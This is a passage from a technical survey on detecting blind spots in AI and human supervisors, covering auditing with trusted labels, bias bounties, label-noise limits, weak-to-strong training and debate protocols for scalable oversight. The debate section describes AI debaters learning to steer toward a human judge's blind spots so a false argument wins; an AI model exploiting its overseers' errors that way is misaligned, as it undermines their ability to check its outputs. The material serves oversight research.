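The auditor can also help a person locate a blind spot, which Just Train Twice could not do without further work. Its function h scores every example, so a person can look at the examples with the most extreme scores. On PPB, the top three images in the first round were all women, both black and white, and the images with scores near zero were men in suits. After one correction, the top images were all dark-skinned women. The person still has to work out what the images have in common, and faces the same risks as the students in Johnson's study.

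As with clustering, the results depend on the embedding. The figures above for faces come from an outside embedding, trained to compress and reconstruct images. When the auditor used the second-to-last layer of the gender classifier instead, the error rate for dark-skinned women on PPB fell only to 17.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network trained to recognize gender keeps less information about skin color.

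### Errors that cancel out

Multiaccuracy limits the average bias in a region, which can be zero even if the supervisor is usually wrong there. Suppose the blind spot's 240 errors were evenly split between wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections:

| Answers in the blind spot | Number | Wrong verdicts | Average of f(x) − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 150 | 120 | +0.8 |
| Rejected | 150 | 120 | −0.8 |
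| All | 300 | 240 | 0 |

The whole region would pass at any tolerance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a similar example, where everyone in a group has a 50% chance of some outcome. A model that predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half is right on average, but it gives different predictions for people who have the same chance.

Their stronger property, multicalibration, exposes such errors. A model is calibrated if its predictions match the actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 should have the label 1. Multicalibration requires calibration in every region of the family, up to a tolerance. In the table, the supervisor gives every approved answer a 1, but only 20% of these answers are correct, so it fails this requirement.

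Multiaccuracy Boost can also catch this case, because it first separates high scores from low ones. With yes-or-no verdicts, that amounts to conditioning on the prediction. The approved answers in the blind spot are 1.5% of all answers, so the number to compare with α is 0.015 × 0.8 = 0.012. Finer scores need more than two parts, and full multicalibration checks each score level separately.

A multicalibrated model can still be useless in a region if the family is too coarse. Suppose half of the answers in a region are correct, and an AI judge gives all of them a score of 0.5. The judge is perfectly calibrated there, but its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The audit reveals this only if some function in the family separates the two.

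Kim and colleagues' bound on the error rate itself also requires the family to contain a function that nearly reproduces the correct labels inside the region. If the function reproduces them exactly and is zero elsewhere, the error rate in the region is at most 2α / P(S). For a region with 3% of the cases, this bound is 67% at α = 0.01 and about 7% at α = 0.001. An auditor therefore needs a good deal of information about the correct labels to certify accuracy, whereas for average bias it only has to recognize the region.

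### Why the search is hard

Kearns and colleagues studied audits that look for regions where a classifier's approval rate or false positive rate is unusual. A supervisor's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it approves. Suppose a supervisor approves half of all wrong answers, but 80% of those in a region that contains a fifth of them. Guessing "approved" inside the region and "rejected" outside would then predict its verdicts on wrong answers correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Conversely, any rule that predicts the verdicts better than chance marks out a region where the approval rate is unusual.

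Finding a region is therefore about as hard as finding such a rule. This problem is called weak agnostic learning. If some function in a family predicts the labels clearly better than chance, the task is to find one that does at least somewhat better than chance. Kearns and colleagues prove the equivalence for their audits, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar one for multicalibration. Weak agnostic learning is very hard in the worst case, even for simple families. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the bad region among combinations of yes-or-no properties, or among regions on one side of a flat boundary in the data. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that auditing for flat boundaries in general stays hard even if the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, but it gives a method with guarantees for boundaries that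 pass through the origin.

Worst cases may be rare in practice. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to search for groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime, and they report that it worked well. If the auditor returns a region, anyone can check it on fresh examples, however the auditor found it. But when the search is hard, an auditor that returns nothing may have missed a region where the supervisor is wrong. Kim and colleagues' formal guarantee for a whole family of regions assumes an auditor that provably searches that family.

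An auditor can use regression to search all linear functions of an embedding efficiently. However, a linear function rises gradually across the data and is not the indicator of a region, so the bound α / P(S) doesn't apply to the region where the function is high.

### How many labels an audit needs

The number of labels an auditor needs grows much more slowly than the number of regions. A set of d yes-or-no properties defines 2^d groups, and Kearns and colleagues note that a sample on the order of d/ε² is enough to estimate a simple rate for all of them to within ε.

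Twenty properties define about a million groups. If the supervisor's error rate is 4%, as in the worked example, a standard statistical bound (Bernstein's inequality) shows that roughly 15,000 trusted labels are enough to estimate the product of size and bias to within 0.01 for every group at once, with 95% confidence. With the expert's 1,000 rechecked answers, the margin is about 0.044. The example's blind spot has a product of only 0.024, so an audit of that size could not rule it out.

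An audit with 1,000 labels might still find the blind spot, because the roughly 24 errors from that region should stand out if one of the 20 properties describes it. Proving that no such region exists requires more labels than finding one.

Correcting the supervisor takes even more labels, because each round uses fresh ones. Kim and colleagues' general bound on the number of labels grows with 1/α⁴, so making the tolerance α five times stricter could require 625 times as many. They did not try to optimize this bound, and their experiments used far fewer labels.

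### Letting outsiders propose regions

All these audits depend on someone choosing the family well. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) drops that requirement by adapting the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who report security flaws. Anyone may submit a region, however complicated its definition, together with a replacement model that does better there. The replacement model shows that improvement is possible, whereas a high error rate alone may only mean that the cases are hard, as with covered faces.

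The organizers test each submission on a holdout set of labeled examples that they keep private. They score it by multiplying the region's share of the data by the drop in the region's error rate. A model that judged every answer in our blind spot correctly would score 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024. If the score is high enough, the organizers use the replacement inside the region, and the overall error rate falls by exactly the true value of this product. The process must end because the error rate can't fall below zero. If the supervisor starts at 4% error and every accepted improvement lowers that by at least one percentage point, there can be at most four improvements.

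A later replacement might overlap an earlier region and undo its repair. To prevent this, the method can send the affected cases back to an earlier version of the model. After it accepts an improvement for a region, the error rate there never rises by more than a small amount. This is an advantage over the ordinary repairs that Plumb and colleagues describe, in which fixing one blind spot often made others worse.

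The formal guarantee is expensive because participants can learn from each acceptance or rejection and adapt their next submission to the holdout set. For up to U submissions, improvements of size ε and a failure probability δ, the required number of holdout examples is

n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³

With 1,000 submissions, ε = 0.024 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 50 million labels. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention techniques that would reduce the number by a factor of √(1/ε), or about 6.5 here, to about 8 million. These are worst-case figures that allow participants to submit anything, and checking one region named in advance takes far fewer labels. But if a supervisor's trusted labels come from experts, the full guarantee would require more of them than anyone could pay for.

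The researchers tested the update procedure on US census data, starting with a deliberately crude model and 11 known demographic groups, and held a preliminary bounty event in an undergraduate class. They acknowledge that the method can't find problems in cases missing from the data or problems that depend on unrecorded features. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes concerns that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little reason to act on the results.

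### Does the correction help in practice?

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test, with about 40,000 experiments using 10 models on 8 datasets of tables, images and text. To keep the comparison fair, they also trained the uncorrected models on the examples that multicalibration would have used for corrections.

Models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated in the subgroups too, so the correction added little for them, but it did help poorly calibrated models. Sometimes an ordinary calibration method, which adjusts all scores by one common rule and ignores subgroups, was enough. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that on some benchmarks one such method, isotonic regression, gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a special correction.

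But the choice of ordinary method matters. In a test on US census data reported in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), isotonic regression reduced a measure of subgroup miscalibration from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling, another common method, raised it to 0.406.

In theory, a well-trained model may need little correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that correcting a violation also lowers the model's loss, so a network that has already minimized its loss should have few violations left that a simple auditor could find. This argument assumes that the model trained on the auditor's trusted labels. It does not apply to a person or an AI judge, since neither has trained on them.

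### Correcting AI judges

The simplest correction for an AI judge adjusts for one suspected bias. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) fits a judge's scores to a small set of trusted labels and includes the length of each answer in the fit, because AI judges often score long answers higher regardless of quality. Adding length improved the ranking of the systems being evaluated, but this correction requires someone to suspect length beforehand.

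*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to AI judges without naming the biases. The judge, a language model with 30 billion parameters, compares two answers and states how confident it is that the first is better. The method, CaLLM, passes this confidence and a compressed version of the difference between the two answers' embeddings to a program called MCGrad. MCGrad searches these numbers for groups in which the judge's confidence doesn't match human preferences, and corrects the confidence.

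The researchers checked three known biases on five datasets of human preferences: favoring an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because it comes from the judge's own model family. For each bias, they measured the largest gap that builds up between the judge's confidence and the human preferences within any affected group. The table gives the median reduction in this gap compared with the uncorrected judge.

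| Bias | CaLLM, biases not named | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 64% | 36% |
| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Model family | 46% | 31% |

CaLLM also raised the judge's agreement with human preferences by 4.6 percentage points on average, and from 63% to 69% on a set of safety comparisons. This is the best evidence so far that an audit can correct an AI judge's biases without being given a list of them.

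When the researchers named the biases by adding group labels to the input, the remaining length bias fell by a further 32% on average. Their theory explains why. A correction that works from an embedding can miss a bias if the embedding captures neither who belongs to the group nor where the judge makes its mistakes. They construct cases in which a judge passes every check on the embedding but is still biased in a group. Adding the group's label to the input removes this gap.

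The main results cover biases that other researchers had already documented, so they don't provide a success rate for unknown ones. CaLLM also adjusts the judge's confidence without describing the groups it has corrected, so a developer may get a better judge without learning what was wrong with it. The experiments covered only comparisons between two answers, and extending the method to judges that score one answer at a time remains future work.

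The guarantee also weakens for rare groups, for the same reason as in the bound α / P(S). The smallest dataset had 709 comparisons. A blind spot covering 3% of them would contain about 21, and the method would have to learn its correction from even fewer, because the researchers held out a fifth of the data in each round for testing.

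## What can be found when the only labels are the supervisor's own?

All the audits in the previous section needed trusted labels, which nobody has in situation C. Suppose a developer has the 10,000 answers from the worked example and the supervisor's verdict on each. No method can determine from these alone whether the verdicts are badly wrong somewhere.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the supervisor approved 270 of the 300 answers in the region and rejected the other 30. Two different worlds fit these verdicts:

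| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the region that the supervisor approved | 270 | 270 |
| Answers in the region that it rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Approved answers that are really correct | 30 | 270 |
| Rejected answers that are really incorrect | 30 | 30 |
| Supervisor's accuracy in the region | 20% | 100% |
| Supervisor's accuracy overall | 96% | 98.4% |

World A is the worked example, with all 240 errors being wrongful approvals. In world B, the supervisor is right about every answer in the region. The other 9,700 answers are the same in both worlds. The developer sees only the first two rows of the table, so their file is the same in both worlds.

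A search method takes this file and returns a list of suspicious regions. The file is the same in both worlds, so the list is too. Listing the region is a success in world A and a false alarm in world B. Adding randomness doesn't help. If a method flags the region with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in world A and q in world B. These add up to 1, so in at least one world the method is wrong with probability at least 1/2.

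More data wouldn't help either. If x is an answer, y its true label and ỹ the supervisor's verdict, then

P(x, ỹ) = P(x) Σ_y P(y | x) · P(ỹ | x, y)

The developer can estimate P(ỹ | x), the distribution of the supervisor's labels, as precisely as they like. But it depends on both the truth, P(y | x), and the supervisor's mistakes, P(ỹ | x, y), and many different pairs of these give the same P(ỹ | x). *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) concludes that nobody can estimate both without a further assumption.

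Knowing one of them would be enough. If we knew that the supervisor approves every correct answer in the region and eight ninths of the incorrect ones, we could calculate the share s of correct answers. The supervisor approves 90% overall, so s + (1 − s) × 8/9 = 0.9, which gives s = 10%, as in world A. But measuring those approval rates requires trusted labels.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that a learner can't always find the best prediction from the supervisor's labels alone, even under favorable conditions. They assume that the true label is certain for some inputs, and that the supervisor is always at least slightly more likely to approve a correct answer than an incorrect one. They then compare two scenarios that differ at a single input. In the first, two thirds of the cases with that input are positive, and the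 supervisor mislabels a quarter of those. In the second, one third are positive, and the supervisor mislabels a quarter of the negatives. Half of the observed labels for that input are positive in both scenarios, although the best prediction is "positive" in the first and "negative" in the second.

Every learning method has some case in which its expected error exceeds the best possible by at least ρ/16, however many labels it receives, where ρ is an upper limit on the sum of the two mislabeling rates. Training on the labels as they are already comes within a constant factor of this bound, so a correction method would need more information to do much better.

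### What each method would flag

In situation C, the earlier methods can only compare a student with the supervisor's labels. Their results depend on what the student has learned to do in the region:

| Method | Student copies every verdict | Student disagrees with 240 verdicts in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | no errors to cluster | one dense group of 240 "errors" |
| Auditing | passes at any tolerance | fails at any tolerance below 0.024 |
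| Training twice | empty error set | all 240 answers get more weight |

The middle column shows why SpotCheck needed clean test labels. In the last column, all three methods point to the right place, but they would return the same thing in world B, where the student is wrong about those 240 answers and the supervisor is right. In world A, correcting the student with Multiaccuracy Boost would push it toward the supervisor's mistake, as Just Train Twice would.

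Another problem with training twice is that its error set shows what is hard for the first model to learn, and a blind spot may be easy to learn. If a supervisor approves nearly every answer about dates, a briefly trained student may already have copied that mistake. The error set might then contain only the 30 date answers that the supervisor rejected.

Students already trained on a large amount of text are a partial exception. If that text contains evidence about which answers are correct, it would differ between the two worlds, and the argument above would no longer apply. This may be part of why the larger students in Burns and colleagues' study copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Such a student is a second source of information, but it is useful only if the people who wrote the text did not make the same mistake as the supervisor.

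### When wrong labels can be undone

Researchers on label noise, the general name for errors in training labels, have worked out which kinds of error a learner can overcome. For yes-or-no labels, the answer depends on what the chance of an error varies with:

| The error rate depends on | Can the labels alone lead to the best classifier? |
|---|---|
| nothing | yes, if the rate is below one half |
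| the true label | only with further knowledge or assumptions |
| the example | yes, if the rate is below one half everywhere |
| both | no, without further assumptions |

The third row comes from *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016). If the chance of mislabeling a blurred photograph doesn't depend on what it shows, the right label is still the more common one, and a student with enough data will learn it.

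The second row sets a strict condition. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, assume that the learner knows how common each true class is but not the error rates. They prove that the noisy labels then determine the best classifier only if there are two equally common classes. Nobody can check from the noisy labels whether the classes are equally common.

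A blind spot like the one in world A belongs in the last row, because the supervisor makes its mistakes in one region and only on incorrect answers. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much usable signal remains in the labels in such cases. For yes-or-no labels, it subtracts one half from the supervisor's approval rate for a kind of answer, then divides by the true rate minus one half. A negative ratio counts as zero. In world A's blind spot, the supervisor approves 90% of the answers and 10% are correct, so the ratio is 0.4 / (−0.4) = −1, and the labels there contain no usable signal.

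If such blind spots make up a share ε of all cases, no learner can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the best possible. Even a student that knew exactly where the blind spots were could do no better in the worst case than guess at random inside them. If ε is 3%, this limit is 1.5 percentage points above the best possible error rate, while ordinary training on the supervisor's labels can end up as much as 3 points above it, plus an amount that shrinks with more data.

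Some papers add assumptions to restore a unique answer, but a blind spot tends to violate those assumptions. *MIND* (2026) assumes that errors come from a limited number of "error modes", each with its own error rates, and that the right label dominates within each mode. In world A, the supervisor approves 89% of the incorrect answers in the region, so the wrong label dominates for those answers.

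*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) instead uses more labels per example. It finds that with C classes, each example needs at least 2C − 1 noisy labels, which is also enough, so a yes-or-no question needs three. The labels must be independent, but asking the same supervisor three times about a date program may produce the same mistake three times. The paper takes the extra labels from an example's nearest neighbors, but in a blind spot most of those labels are wrong too.

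### Preferences and mistakes

Anyone who tries to learn what people want by watching what they do faces a similar problem. A chess player who keeps losing may want to win but play badly, or may be losing on purpose.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents their preferences, and a planner p, which turns preferences into actions and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any R, some planner produces that behavior from R, even if it does so by ignoring R and always producing the same behavior. Watching the person in more situations may not help, since we can adjust the planner to fit those as well.

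The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and show that this isn't enough. Reversing both the preferences and the planner describes a person who wants the opposite and reliably acts against those wants. This person behaves in exactly the same way, and the description is barely longer. An explanation with only fixed habits and no preferences is about as short as any can be. They argue, though they don't prove, that the explanation most people would accept is longer, because it has to specify every bias in detail.

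For a supervisor, the truth corresponds to the preferences and the verdicts correspond to the behavior. Suppose a supervisor approves half of all programs but 90% of those that handle dates. Either date programs are unusually good or the supervisor is unusually lenient with them. Each explanation requires one exception, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either.

Simplicity depends on the programming language, and in some language the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection, but someone would have to know the true explanation to pick that language. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which reversing a preference takes little code.

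A better reply is that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions beyond simplicity that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient.

Plausible priors also help with supervisors, up to a point. An experienced programmer knows that code for dates is easy to get wrong, and so would suspect that the supervisor is lenient rather than that the programs are good. But the verdicts fit both explanations equally well, so if leniency seemed four times as likely before the programmer saw them, it will still seem four times as likely afterward. Such a prior is useful for deciding where an expert should look first, but if it is mistaken, no amount of the supervisor's labels will correct it. For a region nobody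 has thought of, people will have only very general priors, such as that supervisors misjudge whatever takes a long time to check.

### What breaks the tie

The most direct way to tell world A from world B is with a trusted label. If an expert rechecks one approved answer from the region, there is an 89% chance it will be wrong in world A and no chance in world B. The hard part is knowing to check that region. A second supervisor can also help tell the two worlds apart if it doesn't share the blind spot.

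A supervisor's mistakes can sometimes be found without an outside source, because the task limits which answers can be correct together. If a task has only one right answer and the supervisor approves two programs that return different dates for the same input, it was wrong at least once. But this check exposes only inconsistent mistakes, so it would miss a leap-year error shared by every program the supervisor approved.

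The remaining option is to assume a limit on how much is wrong. Assuming that the supervisor errs on at most 2% of answers rules out world A, where it errs on 4%. It also means that a region where 80% of the verdicts are wrong can hold at most 2.5% of the answers. Such a limit makes it possible to accept only conclusions that would hold under any errors within it, though it doesn't locate a blind spot.

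### Debate with a human who is sometimes wrong

This last idea comes from work on debate, a proposed way of checking AI systems on questions too complex for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and each points out flaws in the other's argument until their disagreement narrows to a small question that a human can settle. Bowkis and colleagues caution that some of these small questions may still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree. If the human has a blind spot on such a question, the AI arguing for the wrong answer can win.

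In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that we don't know which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions to reject, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human's answer with any other.

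Alice can then win only if her argument still holds under every replacement Bob could make. If all the human's errors fit within the limit, Bob could choose exactly those questions and correct the answers, so Alice can't win by relying on the errors, even if the developer doesn't know where they are.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. A human judges each paper. If ε is 3% of these judgments, Bob may replace two of them. If 66 papers support the claim, Bob must overturn 17 judgments, so Alice wins. If 50 do, he needs to overturn just one, so Alice loses even if all 50 judgments were right.

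Irving's result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters could only handle sets of questions they can describe efficiently, though this may matter less for blind spots, which are describable by definition. Bob's set would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate, asking the copy about each question as it comes up, and testing on a random sample that the copy doesn't reject too many. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving has no solution to that problem yet.

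A more basic difficulty is that ε could be a fraction of the questions people ordinarily receive or of those that trained debaters end up asking, and Irving points out that these may be very different. In the worked example, the supervisor is wrong on 4% of ordinary answers, but debaters who learned to steer toward the blind spot could raise that to 80% of the questions asked. If ε is 4% of the questions asked, Bob can replace only one answer in 25, and a false argument can win. If ε is 4% of ordinary questions, Bob can replace every answer in the blind spot, because it holds only 3% of ordinary questions. Alice then can't win with any argument that depends on the blind spot, even a true one.

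Wei Dai raised an extreme version of this second problem in the comments. In it, the human can reliably tell whether any computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one particular program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could overturn every one of them. Alice would have little chance of winning unless she could prove her claim independently.

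Wei Dai also asked how anyone could set ε in situation C. One of Irving's two replies was that, in some cases, a team of experts with more time can give more accurate answers, and comparing these with the human's answers gives some idea of ε. This amounts to obtaining trusted labels. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, similarly assumes that an output's true quality can be known in theory.

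The other reply was to raise ε until the debate stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". The resulting ε is the largest error rate that the developer can guard against while the debate still makes useful progress, and it may be well below the human's real error rate.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single number was too crude. Tired people make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated people make directed and predictable ones. Dearnaley would have AI systems study these patterns and compensate for them, but the systems would already need to be aligned well enough to do the research honestly.

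Later work formally requires robustness to wrong answers. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, as in the case of 50 papers out of 99. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single AI system instead of two debaters. The system proves its result to a checker, who consults the human on the order of 1/ε times, ignoring smaller factors, or a few dozen times if ε is 3%. The result must stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers used in the computation change. This specifies which questions ε covers, but the human's error rate on those questions must still be at most ε.

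Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works for random errors, but UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, so a majority may repeat the mistake. It lists as an open problem whether a debate can block questions that exploit such biases.

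Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to asking the human questions and receiving answers can find a flawed step with fewer questions than their own protocol needs, apart from constant factors. Doing better would require using information about how people reach their judgments.

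## Can disagreement stand in for the missing truth?

In situation B, the developer has no trusted labels but can look for disagreements between several imperfect supervisors. A student can provide a similar check if it has information its supervisor lacks, and even a single supervisor may give inconsistent answers. Finding these conflicts takes no expert time, but it doesn't reveal which answer is wrong.

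### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A label model combines the labels of several supervisors and estimates how reliable each one is, without true labels. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simple version that works on three supervisors at a time.

Write each verdict as +1 or −1, and the true label y in the same way. For supervisor i with verdict λᵢ, let aᵢ be the average of λᵢy. This is the supervisor's accuracy minus its error rate, so a supervisor that is right 90% of the time has aᵢ = 0.8. Nobody can observe aᵢ without true labels. But if the supervisors make their mistakes independently, the average of λᵢλⱼ equals aᵢaⱼ, and the developer can observe that. With three supervisors,

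|a₁| = √( E[λ₁λ₂] · E[λ₁λ₃] / E[λ₂λ₃] )

Suppose the developer sees these agreements:

| Supervisors | Share of cases on which they agree | Average of λᵢλⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Then |a₁| = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so supervisor 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for supervisor 2 and 70% for supervisor 3. Two supervisors would not be enough, because they have two unknown accuracies and only one agreement rate. Three supervisors that were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same table, so the developer also has to assume that most supervisors do better than guessing.

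The formula's weak point is its assumption that judges make mistakes independently. Suppose two AI judges share the worked example's blind spot of 300 answers, where they always give the same verdict and are right only 20% of the time. A third judge is right on 90% of these answers, and its mistakes are independent of theirs, so it agrees with them on 26%. On these answers, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% for the two faulty judges and 26% for the good one.

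### Searching for each supervisor's weak regions

A standard label model gives each supervisor one accuracy for all cases, so it can't represent a blind spot. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp et al., 2023) lets a supervisor's accuracy fall with distance from the kind of case it handles best. Its example is a bank that labels loan applications with a rule about credit scores. The rule may work well for people born in the country and badly for immigrants, who have had less time to build a credit history. In a census dataset, one of the researchers' labeling rules was right for 90% to 100% of people in one group and only 60% to 70% in the other.

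When the groups are known, the method uses agreements between supervisors to estimate each one's accuracy in each group. Where a supervisor is weak, the method replaces that supervisor's verdict on an example with its verdict on a similar example from the group it handles well. On a bank marketing dataset, this raised the accuracy of the final classifier from 67.4% to 87.6%, compared with 91.2% for a classifier trained on true labels.

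Shin and colleagues also tried the method without known groups, which brings it close to slice discovery in situation B. They ran Domino on each supervisor's outputs but gave it the label model's combined labels instead of correct ones, so the slices it returned were regions where that supervisor disagreed with the combined label. They then applied their correction to these slices and trained a classifier on the result.

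They tested this on five datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark for learning from several imperfect sources. The table shows F1 scores for two of them. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found. The middle column covers three versions of the correction.

| Dataset | Combined labels only | With slice discovery and correction | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
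| Mushroom | 0.866 | 0.790, 0.903, 0.935 | 0.982 |
| Census | 0.551 | 0.568, 0.547, 0.552 | 0.634 |

On Mushroom, the best version closed more than half of the gap to true labels, but the worst version made performance worse. On a third dataset, Tennis, the three versions ranged from 0.575 to 0.819. Someone without true labels would have trouble knowing which version to use.

These scores also measure the final classifier, not the slices, so we don't know how many slices were real blind spots. If most supervisors share a blind spot, the combined label will be wrong there too, and the search would then wrongly report the supervisors that are right as having the blind spot.

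### A student as a second opinion

If there is only one supervisor, a student that already knows a lot about the subject can supply the second opinion. Suppose a student is right on 95% of the 10,000 answers in the worked example, and its mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. It would disagree with the supervisor on 231 of the 300 answers in the blind spot, or 77%, but on only 6.5% of the others. More than half of the disagreements would be the student's own mistakes, yet the blind spot would still be easy to see. If the student had instead copied 90% of the supervisor's mistakes in the blind spot, it would disagree on only 27 of the 300 answers, or 9%, which would be hard to tell from the rate elsewhere.

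Whether a student copies the mistakes in its training labels depends on how those mistakes are structured. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real small model. They flipped labels at random in one set and flipped the labels of the longest questions in another. Students trained on these sets reached very different accuracies.

The type of error also affected how soon students began to copy it. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a small model's real errors, they often improved at first and then began to copy the errors. With errors on the longest questions, the copying began much sooner. This is discouraging because "the longest questions" is the kind of simple, describable region where a blind spot can occur.

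A student may therefore be most useful as a check early in training, but it is hard to know when to stop. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared stopping where the student scored best against true labels with stopping where it scored best against the supervisor's labels. Stopping by true labels closed about 10 percentage points more of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels.

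A different training objective worked better. It rewards the student partly for matching the supervisor and partly for being confident in its own predictions. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, this objective closed nearly 80% of the gap, up from about half, mainly by making the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But it closed only about 5% of the gap on average when the prompt already contained the supervisor's verdict.

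### What the amount of disagreement can prove

Under some conditions, the amount of disagreement guarantees that the student is better than its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the student's average squared difference from the supervisor's labels the misfit, and prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

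where both errors are average squared differences from the truth. In the worked example, the supervisor's error is 0.04. If the misfit is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.03.

The proof represents every possible set of predictions as a point, and all the predictions the student could learn as a region. Training moves the student to the point in its region closest to the supervisor. If the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the truth also lies in it, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

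The developer can measure the misfit without trusted labels. This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument in the previous section, because the theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth. If the student can also represent the supervisor's mistakes, it will copy them, and the misfit will be zero however large the blind spot is. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it doesn't show where the student improved, and the student could still be worse than the supervisor in some region.

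The assumptions are realistic when developers train only the last linear layer of a network, since the set of linear functions is convex. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. The paper also proves a similar result without assuming convexity, for a weighted combination of several student models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

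Experiments support the link between disagreement and improvement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when their mistakes before training were less similar to their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

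When the supervisor was wrong but a student trained on true labels was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. It therefore avoided most of the supervisor's mistakes that a student of its kind could be expected to catch. Even the student trained on true labels failed on some of the cases the supervisor got wrong, and disagreement would be a poor guide to those.

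### When one group is rare

These results don't cover supervisors that learned from data in which one group was rare. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, found that the minority group's share matters both in the data the supervisor learned from (η_ℓ) and in the data it labels for the student (η_u).

Their theory covers regression on a core feature, which determines the label, and a group feature, such as a background. In the simplest case, the two models represent the group feature in unrelated ways, the student gets plenty of labels, and the test data contain both groups equally. The errors are then proportional to

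supervisor: p + (½ − η_ℓ)² s

student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² s

where s measures how far apart the groups are and p, which is at least 2, measures how complex the supervisor's representation of them is.

If the two proportions are equal, the student always does better than the supervisor. But if the minority group made up 40% of the supervisor's training data and only 10% of the student's, the supervisor's error is p + 0.01s and the student's is 1 + 0.09s. With p = 3, the student does worse than the supervisor whenever s is above 25, and more labels from the same supervisor won't help.

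The researchers found a similar pattern with pretrained image models on Waterbirds and three other datasets. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, the student's advantage over it shrank as the student's data became more balanced. These results suggest that collecting extra examples of a rare group to expose a supervisor's weakness there could make the student a less useful second opinion.

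As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about. They use the loss that Learning from Failure uses to make its first network more biased. Here it limits the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. Compared with ordinary training on the supervisor's labels, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21% on Waterbirds, 4% on a dataset of faces and 8% on pictures of cats and dogs.

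The method needs no subgroup labels, but it would not help much in finding a blind spot. When the supervisor was biased and the new data were balanced, the confident examples included fewer from the minority group. The retraining therefore worked partly by leaving out the examples an auditor would most want to see.

### Finding individual wrong labels

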